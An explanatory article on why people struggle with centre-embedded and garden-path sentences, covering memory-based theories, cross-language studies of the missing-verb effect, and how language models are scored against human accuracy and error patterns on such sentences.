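# Human limits on centre-embedded and garden-path sentences as a standard for machine syntax

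## Hard but grammatical sentences, and three ways to score a machine on them

Centre-embedded and garden-path sentences are grammatical, but people often misread them. A centre-embedded sentence has a clause inside another clause, with parts of the outer clause on both sides, as in "The rat the cat chased died". A garden-path sentence first leads readers to assume one structure, which a later word rules out. Linguists and psychologists have studied such sentences since the early 1960s because the errors are evidence of how people assemble a sentence from its words. More recently, researchers have tested language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the same sentences to find out how much syntax (the structure that joins words into phrases and clauses) the models have learned.

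Suppose a model correctly answers every question about a set of sentences that most people misunderstand. It has done better than people by the rules of grammar, but its answers are also less like theirs.

### Nesting one clause inside another

The best-known hard sentence grows out of an easy one. Its embedding level is the number of clauses nested inside the main clause.

- Level 0: The rat ate the malt.
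- Level 1: The rat [the cat killed] ate the malt.
- Level 2: The rat [the cat [the dog chased] killed] ate the malt.

At level 1, the relative clause "the cat killed", with the optional "that" omitted, identifies the rat. At level 2, a second relative clause identifies the cat in the same way, which requires no new rule. Most readers manage level 1 well enough that *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), a paper on testing language models with these constructions, uses a level 1 sentence as its title.

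Without the brackets, level 2 reads "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt." It opens with three nouns, followed by three verbs, and the reader has to pair them from the inside out: the dog chased the cat, the cat killed the rat, and the rat ate the malt. The objects of "chased" and "killed" also come before the verbs. In general, a level *n* sentence opens with *n* + 1 nouns, followed by *n* + 1 verbs, and noun *k* is the subject of verb *n* + 2 − *k*. At level 2, "the rat" is noun 1, so its verb is the third, "ate", and the other two nouns and verbs come between them.

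The same events are easy to follow when the sentence is reordered: "The dog chased the cat that killed the rat that ate the malt." The main statement is now about the dog instead of the rat, but who did what to whom stays the same. Linguists call this structure right-branching because each new clause attaches at the right-hand end, so every clause has its verb before the next one begins. The nursery rhyme that the rat, the cat and the malt come from strings together up to a dozen relative clauses this way.

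The effect also occurs without relative clauses. In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky (1963) compared "that the fact that he left was unfortunate is obvious" with "it is obvious that it was unfortunate that he left". They expected languages to develop such rewordings because the second form puts less strain on memory. Vocabulary doesn't explain the difference either. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) describes templates that use the same words to produce matched pairs like "The lawyer that the plumber betrayed was sleeping" and "The plumber betrayed the lawyer that was sleeping". If a person or a model handles the two sentences differently, the difference must come from how the words are arranged.

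### A garden path, word by word

*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) uses the example "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef." The sentence is grammatical, though it may look like a misprint on a first reading.

At first, "the girl" seems to be the subject, "fed" its verb, and "the lamb" the animal that got the food. These words already form a complete sentence, so when the reader reaches "was", it has no available subject. "The girl" already has a verb, and "the lamb" is the object of "fed". "Was" is the disambiguating word, the one that rules out the first reading. In the correct reading, "fed the lamb" is short for "who was fed the lamb", so somebody served the girl lamb and she was upset. Giving up the first structure and building the second is called reanalysis.

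Experimenters compare such a sentence with an unambiguous control: "The girl who was fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef." The added words "who was" prevent the misreading, so any additional difficulty at "was" in the ambiguous version comes from the ambiguity. Both versions contain a clause nested at level 1, so nesting cannot explain the difference. Researchers disagree about how readers recover from the misreading and how fully they do so.

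### Grammatical and hard to accept

In their 1963 handbook chapter "Introduction to the formal analysis of natural languages", Noam Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller wrote that the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog is "surely confusing and improbable but it is perfectly grammatical" (quoted in Hardt 2025, *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*). They added that its meaning was clear and unambiguous.

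That verdict needs two separate scales, for which Chomsky (1965) supplied the terms in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*. A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules of a grammar, however hard it is to understand, and acceptable to the degree that it seems good to a speaker. Chomsky reserved "acceptable" for utterances that are natural and immediately understood, while experimenters today usually ask people for a rating. One of his examples was "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up". Speakers would avoid it, but the rules assign it a meaning just as they do for "I called up the man who wrote the book that you told me about".

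Chomsky argued that no particular rule could close the gap by making the awkward sentences ungrammatical. Limiting how often a rule may apply would fail too, because the trouble can also arise when several different rules each apply once. The bad sentences share an overall shape, and he blamed memory for many of them.

The two scales reflect Chomsky's broader distinction between competence and performance. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance is the use of that knowledge in real situations, under limits of memory, time and attention. Grammaticality belongs to the study of competence and acceptability to the study of performance. A theory of competence describes an idealised speaker who never forgets, tires or loses track of a sentence.

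Miller and Chomsky used arithmetic to explain how people can have rules for sentences they cannot understand. A person can know the rules of arithmetic perfectly and still get many sums wrong when working in the head. Two devices could give the same answers even if one stored all the rules but had little working space, and the other was designed to handle only the sums the first could finish. With more memory, the first would solve sums it used to fail, without further instruction, while the second would not improve until an engineer redesigned it. Miller and Chomsky held that people resemble the first device because they improve when they get memory aids. The brackets in the list above are one such aid. A reader who can make nothing of the level 2 sentence without brackets can usually work it out with them.

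Readers can also accept sentences that are ungrammatical. Hardt reproduces a level 2 sentence from work by Edward Gibson and James Thomas in 1999: "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired admitted met Jack." Without "admitted", the nurse has no verb and the sentence is ungrammatical. Gibson and Thomas found that people rated sentences with this defect as no worse than the complete ones, a result known as the missing-verb effect.

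Chomsky defined competence as knowledge, which makes the term awkward to apply to machines. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) offer a version that does not presuppose knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions leave open which standard to use.

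### What a language model computes

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Most models use pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter here. Training adjusts the probabilities to fit the words that actually follow in a very large body of text. Nobody gives an ordinary model a grammar. The syntax it has learned shows up in its probabilities, or in the text it produces by choosing one word after another.

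Researchers usually convert the probability of a word into its surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability given the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, and each extra bit means that the word was half as probable. Suppose a model gives "was" a probability of 1/4 after "The girl who was fed the lamb" and 1/64 after "The girl fed the lamb". The surprisals are −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits and −log₂(1/64) = 6 bits. The ambiguity adds 4 bits, making the word sixteen times less probable. These probabilities are invented, but the gap is realistic. For sentences of this type, Timkey and colleagues report an average difference of about 4 bits in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, measured over the disambiguating word and the two words after it.

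Researchers often test a point of grammar with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested, one grammatical and one not. "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" are one such pair. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, or equivalently the lower total surprisal. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) traces this use of minimal pairs to Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen in 2018. BLiMP, a later collection and the main one used in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 phenomena.

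The alternative is to ask the model a question and mark its answer. A few-shot prompt shows the model some worked examples before the test item, for instance four short sentences, each with a question and the right answer. With no examples, the test is zero-shot. When Hardt gave GPT-4, another OpenAI model, level 2 sentences and asked who did what to whom in the innermost clause, it answered 50% correctly zero-shot and 100% after five examples. Those examples were themselves level 2 sentences, so they may have taught the model something about the construction as well as the form of the answer. People in experiments commonly get instructions and practice trials, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that comparing them with a model tested zero-shot is uneven.

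### Three standards, three rankings

A researcher can score a model's answers in three ways. The *rule standard* compares them with the answers that are correct under a grammar. The *human-accuracy standard* compares how often the model is correct with how often people are correct on the same task. Under the third standard, the model should reproduce the *human error profile*, meaning which sentences people get wrong, how often and in what way.

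An experiment by Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), reported in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, shows how much the three scores can differ. They asked people and 31 models comprehension questions about seven hard structures: four types of garden-path sentence, sentences with multiple negatives, sentences with two easily confused nouns, and level 2 centre-embedded sentences. One example of the last type was "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", with the question "Who did the student like?" and the answer "the teacher". People answered 32.3% of the questions about level 2 sentences correctly.

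| Model | Correct on level 2 sentences | Distance from people | Match with the human order of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 66 points | about 0.7 |
| o4-mini | 69% | 37 points | 0.93 |
| Llama-1B | 33% | under 1 point | near 0 |

The last column is a rank correlation over all seven structures. It is 1 if their order of difficulty is the same for the model as for people, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Amouyal and colleagues report the figure for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, as the highest of any model they tested. The other two figures are calculated from their published scores. Both OpenAI models ran with reasoning before the answer set to low.

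GPT-5 does best by a wide margin under the rule standard. Llama-1B, a small model from Meta, comes closest to human accuracy, but its scores on the seven structures are almost unrelated to the human scores, so the agreement on level 2 sentences looks like a coincidence. The model closest to the human order of difficulty is o4-mini, whose ranking differs only in two swapped pairs of neighbours. It still matches the human error profile only partly, because it answered more than twice as many level 2 questions correctly as people did.

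The human-accuracy standard can also be read in two ways. If a model must match the human score of 32.3%, Llama-1B succeeds and GPT-5 misses by a wide margin, but if it must only score at least that high, all three models pass. The rule standard needs a grammar that people agree on. Chomsky doubted that anyone would find a practical test to settle which sentences are grammatical, and Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, deny that natural languages rest on strict rules.

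Human accuracy also depends on the test conditions. Amouyal and colleagues showed participants each word for 400 milliseconds, did not let them look back, and gave them five seconds to answer, counting late answers as wrong. In an informal survey by Hardt that used different level 2 sentences, nine respondents got 61% right. A model that scored 50% would do better than people in the first study but worse than those in the second.

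## Why people lose track of nested clauses

James Thomas, who later tested the missing-verb effect with Edward Gibson, wrote in 1995 that a level 1 sentence is easy to understand but that adding one more clause "produces near incomprehensibility" (quoted in Hardt). Most explanations of that jump in difficulty are based on memory limits. Part of the argument is a theorem, but researchers are still revising the part that must explain why people fail at level 2 rather than at level 5 or level 50.

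### Every finite memory has a ceiling

In sentences such as "The rat the cats chase runs", each verb must match its subject in number, and the verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects. The listener must therefore remember which nouns were singular or plural, and in what order they came, until the verbs begin. Two nouns allow four patterns of singular and plural, three allow eight, and *n* allow 2ⁿ.

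Ten nouns, each singular or plural, allow 1,024 patterns. If a device's memory has only 1,000 possible states, at least two of those patterns must leave it in the same state. From then on the device treats the two alike, so for one of them it will accept a wrong verb or reject a right one. A device with a larger memory fails in the same way once there are enough nouns. Right-branching sentences don't cause this problem. In "The dog chases the cats that kill the rat that eats the malt", each verb agrees with the noun just before it, so the device doesn't need to store any earlier nouns.

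In 1959 Chomsky proved, for the phrase-structure grammars he was then studying, that a device with a fixed memory can handle a language exactly only if some grammar of that language has no unlimited centre-embedding. Miller and Chomsky applied this to speakers in 1963. Whatever grammar people have in their heads, a finite brain will fail at some level of nesting.

The theorem doesn't specify the level of nesting at which people lose track. People can repeat a seven-digit telephone number, yet they lose track of the level 2 sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog, which has only three nouns to remember. A theory of such a low limit has to explain what uses up their memory.

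Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at MIT, proposed an early explanation in 1960. He imagined a device that builds a sentence from the top down and from left to right. It splits the sentence into a subject and a verb phrase, puts the verb phrase in a temporary store and starts on the subject. If the subject has parts, the device works on the first and stores the rest. Yngve called the number of items in the store the depth of the sentence at that point. He took the maximum depth to be about seven, a figure he borrowed from Miller's work on immediate memory.

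Yngve's account explains why right-branching sentences are easy, since the device has emptied most of the store before each new clause begins. But his limit is too high, because people can't follow the rat sentence even though it never puts more than four items in the store under ordinary phrase-structure rules. His account also wrongly predicts that left-branching structures are hard, because unfinished phrases pile up at the start. People easily understand "Kim's brother's friend's car", for example. Japanese can put a whole clause at the start in the same way. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare include a Japanese sentence about an aunt who believes a babysitter's report that one child bullied another. The sentence is hard when the aunt is mentioned first, because the babysitter's clause then sits in the middle of the aunt's clause, and the bullying clause sits inside the babysitter's. It is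 easier when the babysitter's clause comes before the aunt, because only the bullying clause is then nested inside another.

### Gibson's two costs

Gibson's 1998 theory, which he revised in 2000 as dependency locality theory, replaced the single store with two demands on the reader. *Storage* is the number of items the reader still needs to finish the sentence grammatically. *Integration* is the effort of attaching the current word to the words it belongs with, and it grows with the distance between them.

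The sentence "The reporter who the senator attacked ignored the president" has one level of nesting. Adding "who Mary met" after "senator" makes it two. In both versions, the object of "attacked" is the reporter, who has already appeared, so there is a gap after the verb where the object would normally go. In Gibson's theory, the reader expects this gap from the word "who" onwards, so it counts as one item in storage, just like an expected noun or verb.

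The difficulty of integrating a word into the sentence is scored in points. A noun or verb that introduces a new person, thing or event adds 1 point, and each link back to an earlier word adds 1 more for every such noun or verb in between.

| Word | Still needed in the level 2 sentence | Storage, level 1 | Storage, level 2 | Integration, level 1 | Integration, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | noun, main verb | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
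| reporter | main verb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| who | main verb, second verb, its gap | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| the | the same three and a noun | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| senator | main verb, second verb, its gap | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| who | three verbs, two gaps | – | 5 | – | 0 |
| Mary | three verbs, two gaps | – | 5 | – | 1 |
| met | main verb, second verb, its gap | – | 3 | – | 3 |
| attacked | main verb | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
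| ignored | object noun | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| the | object noun | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| president | nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox, 2026) uses the storage total of five at "Mary" to illustrate Gibson's theory. By the same rules, storage never exceeds two in the right-branching version, "Mary met the senator who attacked the reporter who ignored the president".

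The 7 at "attacked" is the sum of three parts. The verb itself adds 1. Its link to "senator" crosses "Mary" and "met", which adds 2. The link from the gap after the verb back to the first "who" crosses "senator", "Mary", "met" and "attacked", which adds 4. Kajikawa and colleagues instead place the integration peak at the main verb, where it falls if one counts only the links between subjects and verbs (0, 2 and 4).

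In Gibson's theory, storage and integration draw on one pool of resources, so a reader who is holding many expectations has less left for attaching the current word and slows down. Kajikawa and colleagues list controlled experiments in English, Japanese, Slovenian and Spanish that found the predicted slowdown. The evidence for integration is more mixed. Laboratory studies with specially written sentences often find that people read more slowly when the words they must connect are farther apart, and *Consequences of the Serial Nature of Linguistic Input for Sentenial Complexity* (Grodner and Gibson, 2005) reported two reading experiments that support this. In studies of people reading ordinary stories and articles, though, the effect sometimes vanishes or reverses. Gibson (2025) still derives many effects in reading and brain activity from the difficulty of connecting distant words.

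A weakness of the storage count is that it weights every expected item equally. Kajikawa and colleagues instead used BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to estimate in bits how much each earlier word changes the predictions for the words still to come. Over 30 pairs of sentences, the total averaged 303 bits for level 2 sentences and 251 bits for right-branching ones. The difference is in the right direction, and calculating it required no grammar, but a load one fifth larger is a small difference to explain a failure as complete as the one Thomas described. The new measure and a grammar-based count also explained largely separate parts of the variation in reading times, so they may not measure the same load.

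### Finding the right noun again

A reader may also store everything and then fail to find it. Richard Lewis and Shravan Vasishth built a 2005 model on this possibility. Gordon and Lowder (2012) place it among theories that trace difficulty to encoding, storage and retrieval. In the model, each noun goes into memory with its features, such as being a subject, being singular or naming something alive. A verb then triggers a search for a noun with the features it needs. Memories fade with time, and when several nouns fit, they compete.

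In the rat sentence, "killed" needs an animate subject, and the rat, the cat and the dog all qualify. The reader's memory search may return the wrong animal, or return the right one slowly. If this interference causes the difficulty, three similar nouns should be harder to process than three dissimilar ones. In Gibson's theory, similarity should not matter, because storage load depends only on how many items the reader is still expecting. His theory also places the greatest difficulty at the innermost noun, before any verb has arrived, while interference places it at a verb.

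### Testing memory with and without grammar

In 1964, George Miller and Stephen Isard ran the first experiment on the question, asking people to memorise centre-embedded sentences and right-branching equivalents. According to Larkin and Burns (1977), in *Sentence comprehension and memory for embedded structure*, recall dropped sharply once a sentence had more than one embedded clause. People also find such sentences hard to understand, but the result doesn't show whether they forgot them because the sentences exceeded their memory or because they never worked out the structure.

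Larkin and Burns tried to separate the two by testing pairing without grammar. Some of their 79 students heard lists of digits, of letters followed by digits, or of nouns followed by verbs. They had to pair the first item with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on, as subjects pair with verbs in a centre-embedded sentence. Another group heard real sentences, such as "The wall that the tapestry that the curator viewed covered crumbled", and restated them as simple ones. The table gives the average number of correct pairs. Two pairs correspond to a level 1 sentence and five to level 4.

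| Material | 2 pairs | 3 pairs | 4 pairs | 5 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.89 | 2.26 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Letters and digits | 1.80 | 2.07 | 1.68 | 1.46 |
| Nouns and verbs | 1.75 | 1.47 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Sentences | 1.69 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

Random matching produces one correct pair on average, however long the list is, so the students who heard sentences were close to guessing at levels 3 and 4.

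Larkin and Burns concluded that an overloaded short-term memory is enough to explain the difficulty, and that performance falls smoothly with no special break between levels 1 and 2. The last two rows support the first claim well, because people who only had to pair nouns with verbs did about as badly as people who had to understand a sentence. The second claim is less convincing, because the digit group improved from two pairs to three while the sentence group got worse. The statistical test found no reliable difference in how steeply the groups declined, but each group had fewer than twenty people, and the scores for words and sentences had little room left to fall. Even at level 1, the students missed some of the pairs.

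### The verb that nobody misses

The missing-verb effect provides a more specific test of memory theories. People rate "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack" no worse than the complete sentence. The effect depends on which verb is missing, and omitting the middle one, as in this example, produces it. Gibson and Thomas's 1999 study used a questionnaire. Participants first went through seven practice sentences, with a discussion of possible scores for each. They were told to read every item only once, but they could look back because the page was in front of them.

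Gibson and Thomas attributed the result to forgetting. When readers reach "the clinic", they expect three more verbs. If that is more than they can hold in memory, they forget one, and a sentence with only two verbs seems complete.

In a 1997 version of the experiment that Hardt describes, Morten Christiansen showed participants the words on a screen as they read, and they could not go back to earlier parts. They now rated the sentences with the missing verb better than the grammatical ones. This fits the forgetting account. A reader who has forgotten one expected verb has no place for the third verb of a complete sentence, so the grammatical version seems wrong.

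If readers forget an expected verb because human memory is limited, the effect should appear in every language. Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2010) tested this in English and German. The English results fit the forgetting account, but German readers slowed down when the verb was missing, as they would if they were still expecting it. Vasishth and colleagues attributed the difference to grammar. German subordinate clauses end with their verb, so "because the dog chases the cat" becomes "because the dog the cat chases". German readers therefore get constant practice at keeping track of a verb they haven't reached yet.

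That explanation is uncertain because German and English also differ in other ways. For example, German uses case to mark the roles of nouns, which might help readers keep the clauses apart. In *Cross-Linguistic Differences in Processing Double-Embedded Relative Clauses*, Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth (2016) tested Dutch, which also puts the verb last in subordinate clauses but doesn't mark case on its nouns. In three reading experiments, Dutch speakers did not fall for the illusion in Dutch. However, both Dutch and German speakers fell for it when reading English.

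This last result is the strongest evidence against a universal limit, because a reader's memory capacity doesn't shrink when they switch to English. Reading in a second language may use up some of the memory that nesting needs, however, and these experiments don't rule that out. Frank and colleagues preferred an explanation based on the statistics of each language. They proposed that readers learn from experience which sequences of verbs to expect, and that readers of English have little reason to expect three in a row. A neural network that they trained on both Dutch and English showed the illusion only in English.

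However, the contrast between languages is less clear than these studies suggest. Jana Häussler and Markus Bader reported in 2015 that German speakers also accept sentences with a missing verb, both in a questionnaire without time pressure and in a reading experiment. They attributed this to interference, in which the reader reaches a verb, retrieves the subject of the wrong clause, attaches the verb there and doesn't notice that another verb is missing. In *German Relative Clauses*, Mertzen, Jäger and Vasishth report that French speakers respond as English speakers do. This fits the word-order account, because French also puts the verb before its object. The safest conclusion is that a language can weaken or strengthen the illusion, but whether German or Dutch removes it altogether depends on the sentences and the task.

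### How often anyone writes such sentences

An explanation based on experience depends on which sentences people actually encounter. In *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, Karlsson (2007) collected 119 genuine sentences of level 2 or deeper from English, Finnish, French, German, Latin, Swedish and Danish. The deepest written examples were level 3. In speech, even level 2 was practically absent. Karlsson associates these sentences with writing and traces them to the long periodic style of Aristotle, Cicero and Livy.

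He also found that "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt" belongs to a type that does not occur. Each relative clause in that sentence describes the object of its own verb, as in "the cat *that the dog chased*". The level 2 sentences people do write are built differently. "The claim that the man who called was drunk surprised her" has a relative clause inside a "that" clause inside the main clause, and it is easy to read. By Gibson's rules, its storage peaks at four, the same as for the level 1 sentence about the reporter. Most level 2 experiments, with people and with machines, use the type that writers avoid, so their results don't justify the broad conclusion that people can't understand level 2 sentences.

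Karlsson concluded that unlimited recursion, in which a rule applies again inside its own result, is not a central feature of language in use. This seems right as a description of use, but it doesn't show that the grammar stops at level 3. Suppose one clause in a hundred (an invented figure) had another clause nested in its middle, and that nested clauses were as likely as any others to contain a further one. Level 2 would then occur once in 10,000 clauses and level 3 once in a million, even if the grammar set no limit. Writers can also easily avoid deep nesting, since English nearly always offers a right-branching rewording. A sample of 119 can't distinguish a fixed limit from a steep decline in frequency with depth.

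*On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings* (Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) lists earlier corpus studies that put the maximum depth of embedding at one level in 1969, two in 1982 and three in 2010. This suggests that the maximum depended partly on how much text the researchers searched. Blasi and colleagues ran automatic parsers, programs that work out sentence structure, on about 536 million sentences in 17 languages and found no sharp cut-off in depth. Deeper clauses were shorter, as one would expect if depth makes sentences harder to process. But in sentences with eight or more embedded clauses, writers showed no clear preference for shallow arrangements over deep ones.

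That study cannot settle Karlsson's question either, because Blasi and colleagues did not separate centre-embedding from right-branching, and right-branching clauses can be nested to any depth without becoming much harder to read. Some of the deepest cases were also badly processed tables. The study found no limit on embedding in general, but centre-embedding may still have one.

The rarity of level 2 sentences is better evidence about learning. Children hear almost none of them, so an adult's ability to work one out did not come from practice with that construction.

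### What makes level 2 easier

Michael Kac noticed in 1981 that level 2 sentences become acceptable when the innermost subject is a pronoun, as Warren and Gibson (2002) recount. "The reporter who the senator who I met attacked ignored the president" is still hard to read, but it is better than the version with "Mary". Gibson's theory explains this through integration: the reader already knows who "I" is, so the pronoun introduces no new person and adds no difficulty to the links that cross it. The predicted integration difficulty falls from 7 to 5 at "attacked" and from 5 to 4 at "ignored". Storage stays at five, because the reader is still waiting for three verbs and two gaps, so if storage alone made level 2 sentences hard, the pronoun should not help. Retrieval theories can also explain the improvement, since "I" is less easily confused with a senator or a reporter than another full noun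 would be.

Meaning also helps people match nouns with verbs. Curators view things, tapestries cover things and walls crumble, so a reader of Larkin and Burns's example can match many of the words without paying much attention to their order. Lai and Poletiek, in *Why we do understand the dog that the man walks barks*, base their account on this kind of help from semantic memory, which is general knowledge such as what dogs and men usually do. Larkin and Burns found that plausible pairings reliably helped only in level 2 sentences. They had deliberately kept the clues too weak for anyone to decode a sentence from meaning alone. With stronger clues people would do better, but the experimenter could no longer tell whether they had used the syntax.

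Giving people written aids and extra time is the natural way to test Miller and Chomsky's comparison with arithmetic. Craun and Freedle (1969), in *Observations With Self-Embedded Sentences Using Written Aids NICHD*, started from earlier reports that people reject sentences beyond level 1 as ungrammatical and often can't recover their meaning, and tried to help people with specially structured examples. In Larkin and Burns's summary of the 1970 follow-up, performance "may improve somewhat" when people get rehearsal time and written aids.

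Teaching people to understand centre-embedded sentences has had modest results. When Walter Stolz taught people the construction in 1967, their comprehension did not improve radically. In Larkin and Burns's experiment, people showed no visible improvement after the first 12 of 60 trials. Maija Blaubergs and Martin Braine had more success in 1974, when people who had first been taught the structure understood it less well than right-branching sentences only if there were three or more subject-object phrases. Practice may also explain some good human scores. Lampinen, in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, reanalysed an Italian experiment on verb agreement by Lakretz and colleagues, in which people had 40 training trials with feedback. Even after this training, they seemed to be near chance when they first encountered the hardest items.

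The limit depends on whether the sentence contains a pronoun, whether it describes something plausible, whether people can use pencil and paper, and whether they grew up speaking German. None of these experiments shows that people can follow arbitrary level 3 or level 4 sentences by ear, with or without training. They also don't show that years of training would fail, since none lasted more than a few sessions.

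### Does the grammar have a limit of its own?

Miller and Chomsky explain this as a single grammar used with a limited memory. The grammar allows any level of nesting, but memory limits how many levels a person can follow on a given day. Their best evidence is that everyone who has time to work through the rat sentence with brackets arrives at the same answer. If English speakers' knowledge stopped at level 1, a level 2 sentence would be meaningless to them, and they would disagree about it or give up.

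Christiansen and Nick Chater reject the division between competence and performance. In *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999) and later work, they argue that people have a learned skill at handling sequences, and that its limits are part of the skill, not the effect of limited memory on an unlimited grammar. They object that an unlimited competence is too easy to defend. A linguist can attribute any failure by speakers to performance, so no observation of speakers could count against the grammar.

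They backed the argument with simple recurrent networks, small neural networks that read one word at a time and carry forward a compressed record of the earlier words. Trained on artificial languages with nested structure, the networks processed shallow nesting well and got worse as it deepened, although they had no built-in grammar or depth limit. The networks also reproduced a finding about people. In 1986, Emmon Bach and colleagues found that Dutch speakers understand their language's crossed verb clusters, in which the first noun goes with the first verb, better than German speakers understand nested ones. Crossing needs a more powerful type of grammar than nesting does. If difficulty came from an ideal grammar plus a small memory of the usual last-in, first-out kind, the nested order should be easier.

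Defenders of the single grammar can reply that a small network that degrades as people do shows only that the pattern *can* arise without unlimited rules, not that it arises that way in people. A different account of memory could also explain the Dutch advantage without changing the grammar. In Gibson's theory, for instance, difficulty depends on how far apart the linked words are and how long an expectation has to be held, and crossed clusters can be easier on both counts.

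Christiansen and Chater have more trouble explaining the pronoun sentences. If people learn each type of nesting from exposure, and they almost never encounter doubly nested object relatives, it is odd that replacing "Mary" with "I" makes one easier to understand. In reply, Christiansen can point to his 2007 work with Florencia Reali, which showed that relative clauses like "who I met" are very common in English, so a reader can treat that part of the sentence as familiar and has only the rest to work out. But Grodner and Gibson argue that experience alone does not explain the reading times they found, and that distance between related words adds difficulty of its own.

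Christiansen and Chater can argue that people who agree on a sentence's structure after working it out with pencil and brackets do so by deliberate reasoning. A person who knows how level 1 works can extend the pattern by analogy, but this is more like solving a puzzle than understanding a sentence in conversation. Miller and Chomsky would answer that extending the pattern means applying the same rule again.

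The cross-language results count against the simplest memory explanation, that everyone has the same fixed number of slots. They are weaker evidence against an unlimited grammar, because a defender can say that experience with German trains the memory the grammar relies on. Miller and Chomsky predict that a person with far more working memory, but no more experience of nesting, would handle levels 3 and 4 straight away, whereas on Christiansen and Chater's account the extra memory would help little without practice in using it. The written-aid experiments come closest to testing this, but their result, that people improved "somewhat", is compatible with either prediction.

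## How people misread garden-path sentences

Thomas Bever's 1970 example "The horse raced past the barn fell" has only seven words, yet many people can't make sense of it even on a second or third reading. It means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell. "The horse ridden past the barn fell" has the same structure but is easy, because nobody takes "ridden" for the main verb. Readers of Bever's version settle on a wrong structure, so a theory has to explain why they choose it and what happens to it afterwards.

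### Three common ambiguities

| Ambiguity | Example | First reading | Disambiguating word | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb or reduced relative clause | The horse raced past the barn fell. | The horse ran past the barn. | fell | The horse that was raced past the barn fell. |
| Object or subject | While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed. | Anna dressed the baby. | spit | Anna dressed herself, and the baby spit up. |
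| Noun phrase or sentence complement | The city council argued the mayor's position was incorrect. | The council put the mayor's case. | was | The council argued that his position was incorrect. |

A reduced relative clause leaves out words such as "that was". In the object-or-subject type, the sentence opens with an adverbial clause, which begins with a word like "while" or "since". The noun after that clause's verb looks like the verb's object but is the subject of the main clause. A sentence complement is a whole clause used as an object, as "the mayor's position was incorrect" is after "argued".

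Frazier and Rayner (1982), in *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, suggested why people recover more easily from some garden-path sentences than from others. When readers reach "was incorrect", they need a subject for the verb, and a suitable noun phrase comes right before it. When they reach "fell", no such noun phrase is available, because "the horse" already has a verb and "the barn" is the object of "past". They therefore try to fit "fell" into the sentence as they have read it, although they made the mistake several words earlier, at "raced".

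Comprehension scores don't follow that order. In Amouyal and colleagues' experiment on seven hard structures, people answered 41.7% of questions correctly for reduced relatives, 29.7% for sentence complements and 13.3% for the object-or-subject type. But a score for one type of ambiguity depends partly on the particular sentences and questions. One of the reduced relatives in that experiment was "The chef hired last month worked overtime", where the missing object after "hired" signals early that it isn't the main verb. *Garden-path sentences and the diversity of their (mis)representations* (Ceháková and Chromý, 2023) reports accuracy of only about 20% in a study that used "The player tossed the ball interfered with the other team". After "The policeman saw the lights were off", Amouyal and colleagues asked whether the policeman saw the lights and counted "no" as correct, although a person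 who sees that the lights are off may well be looking at them.

### Choosing the first structure

Bever proposed that listeners rely on two shortcuts. They take a noun, a verb and another noun to be an actor, an action and the thing acted on, and they take the first noun and verb to be the main clause unless something marks them as subordinate. These shortcuts produce the wrong reading in all three examples in the table. Fernanda Ferreira later tested the first shortcut by asking people who did what in spoken sentences. *Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024) recounts that people had more trouble with passives and with sentences like "It was the man the dog bit", where the actor comes second. They had no extra trouble with "It was the dog that bit the man", which is also rare but puts the actor first, so word order explained the errors rather than rarity.

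Word order doesn't explain every preference, however. In "John said Mary left yesterday", people usually connect "yesterday" with the leaving, and Bever's noun-verb-noun rule has no bearing on that choice. In the late 1970s, Lyn Frazier proposed a more general account in two stages. The parser, meaning the mental process that assigns structure to words, first builds a single structure from grammatical categories alone. Meaning and context come in at a second stage, where they can lead the parser to revise. Two principles guide the first stage:

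- *Minimal attachment*: build the structure with the fewest nodes (branching points in a tree diagram) that the grammar allows.
- *Late closure*: where the grammar allows it, attach new words to the phrase or clause already under construction.

After "The city council argued", the parser can attach "the mayor's position" directly to the verb phrase as an object. Making it a subject would require an extra node for a new clause, so under minimal attachment the parser chooses the object. "Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a short distance to him" illustrates late closure. The clause containing "jogs" is still open, so the parser puts "a mile" inside it, leaving "seems" without a subject.

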